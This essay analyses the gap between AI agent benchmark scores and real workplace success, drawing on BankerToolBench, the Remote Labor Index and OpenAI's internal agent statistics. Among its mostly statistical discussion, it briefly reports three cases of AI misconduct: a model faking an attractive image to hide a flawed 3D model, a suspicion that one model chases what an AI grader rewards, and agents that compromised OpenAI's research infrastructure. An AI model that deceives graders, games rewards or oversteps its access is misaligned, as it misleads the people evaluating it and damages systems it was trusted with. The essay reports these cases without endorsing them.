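In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks of the kind junior bankers do. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours. One type of task is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. The agent has to find the company's accounts, project its earnings, lay out the debt, calculate the investors' returns, test how those returns change under other assumptions, and prepare it all for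 a client.

Bankers wrote a rubric for each task, with more than 100 criteria in most of them. Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have, 3 if it is minor, 5 if it is major and 10 if it is critical. An AI grader checks the finished files against the rubric. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, failed nearly half of the criteria, and bankers rated none of its outputs as ready for a client. Much stronger models have come out since then, so the scores no longer show what AI can do. They still show that a model can meet many of the criteria without producing work that is ready for a client.

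### How 90% can be worth nothing

Take an invented rubric that uses the same weights and adds up to 100 points:

| Criteria | Weight each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 critical | 10 | 30 |
| 6 major | 5 | 30 |
| 10 minor | 3 | 30 |
| 10 nice to have | 1 | 10 |

Two drafts each score 90%. The first misses a single critical criterion because it counts the company's debt twice, which puts a wrong price on the company. The second misses every nice-to-have but gets all the substance right, so a banker could send it to a client.

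Averaging scores across jobs further obscures how much of the work is usable. Suppose one agent scores 90% on each of ten jobs because it makes one critical mistake in each. A second agent does eight jobs perfectly and scores 30% on the other two, for an average of 86%. The first agent has the higher average even though none of its work is usable and the second has finished eight jobs.

If only a perfect result counts as usable, and $\bar{S}$ is the average score, then the usable share $U$ can lie anywhere in

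$$0 \le U \le \bar{S}$$

An average of 82% therefore puts no lower limit on the number of finished tasks. (FrontierCode's score, by contrast, does set a lower limit on the share of mergeable changes.)

Some testers avoid the problem by giving no partial credit in the headline score. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* requires every check in a workflow to pass, and uses partial credit only for diagnosis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects, measures the share where human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. That share was 2.5% when the index launched and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Part of the rise may come from test conditions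 that let models show more of their ability. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out that the first tests gave models one hour, and machines with little of the relevant software, for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average.

A draft that is 82% right may still be a good start for someone who can find the other 18%, but that person has to check all of it. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores, and they expect people to hand a task over to AI once its output reaches 100%. This has already happened once, with a basic chart-making task. Epoch dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

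If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail, so the headline result that "no model passed any task" is weaker evidence of poor ability than it sounds. The sample of 11 tasks is also small. A model that met the standard on a fifth of such tasks would fail all 11 about 9% of the time ($0.8^{11}$).

### Ability or unstated standards?

People who grade work for their own organisation know what they want, so they may mark an agent down for breaking a convention nobody told it about or for solving a problem in a way they wouldn't have chosen. The risk is especially high in the Princeton study because its reviewers knew the papers were AI-written and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way.

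Research papers leave a lot unstated too. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study covered in the Russian article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), had AI agents reproduce astronomy results. In 11 of 13 papers from *Nature*, the researchers found ambiguities that allowed more than one method. In a control case from another journal, 12 defensible ways of analysing the same data gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, against a published value of about 2.70. Only one matched, and it depended on a small correction to the measured positions of the stars. The paper mentioned this correction and the agents had its value, but they didn't realise it mattered until they saw its effect on the result.

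A final score can't always show whether a model lacked information or failed to use it. But several of the failures here are hard to blame on unstated standards. BankerToolBench's prompts spelled out more of the industry's conventions than an experienced banker would need, and one of the main obstacles was inconsistency between files, such as a spreadsheet and a slide deck made for the same client. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's own graphic style, and the model produced a chart with too much information. The Princeton agents broke written rules, including a strict limit on the length of the paper. It also takes no knowledge of a house style to see that a run cut off by its token limit isn't evidence of a model's inability.

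Replacing the human graders with AI would introduce other errors. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and a grader would have to open the 3D model to notice. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra in particular pursues what an AI grader would reward. If so, that could help explain why it ranks lower when Epoch's staff do the grading, but nobody has tested this.

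### Giving the model the rubric

A direct test would run the same tasks with the ordinary brief alone, with several pieces of accepted work added, and with the rubric. If an agent scored 65% with the brief and 95% with the rubric, it could do most of the work but hadn't known what the graders wanted. If the rubric raised the score only to 70%, a lack of ability would better explain the failures.

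But the rubric can reveal part of the solution, as the expert plans on EnterpriseOps-Gym did. An item like "notices that the blank runs came from the token limit" gives away what the agent was supposed to discover. The tester should show the agent the items on format, length and house conventions, and hide those that require it to find or decide something. Failures on the hidden items would then be much harder to attribute to the agent not knowing the house conventions.

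The test also needs human work for comparison. Giving a skilled outsider the same brief would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the organisation. If outsiders also averaged 65%, the score would be weak evidence about AI. Epoch's graders should also mark staff members' own first drafts, with the names removed. They might not give their colleagues 100% at the first attempt, just as the maintainers in METR's review turned down some changes written by people.

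## How often agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them

OpenAI has a far larger sample than the 11 tasks Epoch AI graded by hand, because its research staff use coding agents throughout the day and the company can study the sessions afterwards. The tasks are work that researchers wanted done, not tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives success rates from January to July, and a November follow-up with the same main title extends them to October.

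### How OpenAI counted successes

To judge whether an agent had succeeded at each task, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts other agents' sessions into categories. OpenAI measured a task's difficulty by the estimated time a human would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

The results leave out every session whose outcome was uncertain. If these make up a share $u$ of all sessions, and agents succeeded in a share $s$ of the others, the true success rate lies between

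$$(1-u)\,s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,s + u$$

If $u$ were 20% and the measured rate were 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI's graph of success over time omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which removes some of the noisiest results.

The classifier may also be too lenient, as AI judges were with freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Checking whether a program ran is easier than judging a design, but some faults appear only later. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

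In the September account, a task counted as a success even if a person had intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November account describes its successes as tasks that agents complete on their own, so help may be counted differently in the two accounts, and it would be wrong to halve the November figures to exclude assisted successes.

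### Twice the success rate in seven months

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fails most four-to-eight-hour tasks can still complete a multi-day task occasionally or with help, so the announcement does not imply that agents reliably finish several days' work.

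Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's own figures with figures that TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) report from the company's November account.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
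| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

(Inference and serving code is the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.)

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers gave agents half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed 23% of all their tasks of that length. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in the September data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in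 conversation with Codex.

### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents consistently succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests, and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but OpenAI singles out technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents later did best. Still, a changing mix probably can't explain the whole increase. To raise the two-to-four-hour rate by 23 points in the example above, monitoring would have to take another 43% of all requests, all from the category where agents did worst. This is only a rough check, because the rates for each kind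 of work probably combine tasks of different lengths.

Researchers can also lower the success rate by the tasks they choose. As agents improve, people may trust them with problems that are harder but would take a human the same amount of time. Running many agents at once also makes it easier to give one a task it will probably fail. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth had run at least 16.

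The two effects work in opposite directions, and OpenAI's totals don't show which is larger. One remedy is to hold the mix constant, as statisticians do when they follow the price of a fixed basket of goods. If $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ in March and $s_k(d)$ is the success rate on that kind at date $d$, then

$$S_{\text{fixed}}(d) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(d)$$

changes only when success changes within a kind of work. This would correct for a move from serving code to monitoring, but not for researchers choosing harder or easier problems of the same kind.

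The conditions agents worked under also changed. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it moved work on Astra to more secure environments. These restrictions could have made some tasks harder for agents or stopped researchers from delegating them. The median researcher's daily spending on agents, at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The success rates therefore reflect newer models, larger budgets, different tools and probably more practice at giving instructions.

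### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. According to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it shows how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside the company, but only for a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved.

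Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He describes only OpenAI's figure as adjusted, so the two figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies.

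Naam compares Google's and OpenAI's figures with 80% time horizons that he extrapolates from Epoch AI's capabilities index. The extrapolated horizon is about 6 hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's figure, and about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

Agents that reach 80% success only on short tasks can still be useful to people who can check the results. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, though the choice was hypothetical and the researchers work for the company that makes the model. Naam himself cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. He also cites METR's judgment that AI-assisted research probably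 caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

### How much of the gap is real?

The benchmark figures are partly extrapolated, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that number instead reduces the gap to a factor of 15 at OpenAI and 27 at Google. These factors probably understate the gap, since the companies were using newer models by October.

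Familiarity with the work could matter much more. METR's task lengths are mostly the times taken by skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are based on such experts, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take a newcomer up to 160 minutes, and a 9-minute task at Google up to 90.

| | OpenAI | Google |
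|---|---|---|
| Naam's gap | 33 | 41 |
| With 4 hours as the benchmark horizon | 15 | 27 |
| With a tenfold difference in familiarity | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| With both changes | 1.5 | 2.7 |

A tenfold difference thus removes most of OpenAI's gap, cutting it from 5.0 doublings to 1.7. At METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work at OpenAI would be about 6 months behind the benchmark instead of 18.

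A factor of ten is plausible for tasks this short, since METR's contractors took about 12 times as long as its maintainers on jobs of similar length. Adding the contractors' average of 80 extra minutes instead of multiplying by ten leaves gaps of 5.5 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google.

But it isn't clear that the companies' estimates describe experts. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. The session a classifier reads may contain no sign that a particular colleague wrote the code and could fix it in ten minutes. If the classifier's estimates assume a competent engineer who had never seen the code, they are already comparable with METR's and need no correction. The right correction factor could be anywhere from 1 to 10, so OpenAI's gap could be from 3.3 to 33 before any other change.

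Errors in the estimated times probably make the gap look larger. Some tasks labelled as 15 minutes will really take two hours, and when agents fail them, the success rate for short tasks falls. This especially affects an 80% horizon, because a few unexpected failures can bring the success rate for a group of short tasks below 80%.

### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Vague requests and broken tools have a similar effect, and an example shows why Naam needed to adjust for them. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours on reasonable requests, and its success follows METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. If 10% of all requests are hopeless whatever their length, the agent must succeed at 89% of the reasonable ones ($0.8/0.9$) to succeed at 80% overall, which it does only on tasks of up to 9 minutes. If 20% are hopeless, no task is short enough for the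 agent to reach 80%, so its 80% horizon is zero.

The 50% horizon changes much less, falling from 120 minutes to 91 when 10% of requests are impossible. A comparison at 50% would therefore depend more on the agents and less on the requests.

METR checks that its tasks are possible before using them, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist. An estimate of what the model can do should exclude such requests, but a manager deciding how much work to give agents should include them, because staff will keep making them. An agent could ask what the researcher meant, as a human colleague often would, but a classifier might count the researcher's answer as an intervention.

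### What happened to the trend

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks suggest that whether the gap is growing depends on the success threshold used.

Take three hours or so (2.83, the geometric midpoint) as typical of the first group and 5.66 hours as typical of the second. In March, the odds of success were 0.23/0.77 in the first group and 0.13/0.87 in the second, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds. In October it cut them by only 37%. Fitting METR's curve to each pair of rates gives these horizons:

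| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. That fits Naam's observation, but the 80% figures here are sensitive to small errors because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes. Raising or lowering the success rate on the longer tasks by one percentage point puts the 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 20 minutes in October. The same changes leave the 50% horizon between 43 and 58 minutes in March and close to 2 hours 13 minutes in October.

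Agents at OpenAI got considerably better at longer tasks in 2026, unless the classifier or the choice of tasks changed a great deal. The improvement appears slower than on METR's benchmark. If the time horizon doubles every 5 months at OpenAI and every 3.6 months on the benchmark, the ratio between the two doubles about every 13 months. But seven months of data can't establish that the difference will last, and a shift towards harder requests would produce the same pattern even if agents were improving as fast at work as on the benchmark.

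As with METR's horizons, a constant error in the estimated times would change the level of these horizons but not their trend. If a tenth of the requests each month have little chance of success even with better models, they keep the 80% horizon lower than it would otherwise be.

### A fairer comparison

Comparing benchmarks with real work would require running the same agents on both, with the same budget and the same rule about human help. OpenAI could draw a random sample of its researchers' requests, including those with uncertain outcomes, and have people check the classifier's labels. Ideally, the sample would also include work that researchers decided not to delegate. OpenAI could then pay outside engineers to do some of the tasks and compare their times with those of staff who know the code. That comparison would show how much of the tenfold allowance is justified.

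Measuring the trend requires a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI could save a few hundred old requests, along with the code and tools as they were at the time, and give them to each new model. Changes in researchers' habits would then not affect the result. The company would have to keep the eventual solutions out of its training data, which may be difficult when they are part of its own code. Old requests would also become less typical as the work changed, so OpenAI would need to add new ones and run the earlier models on those too.
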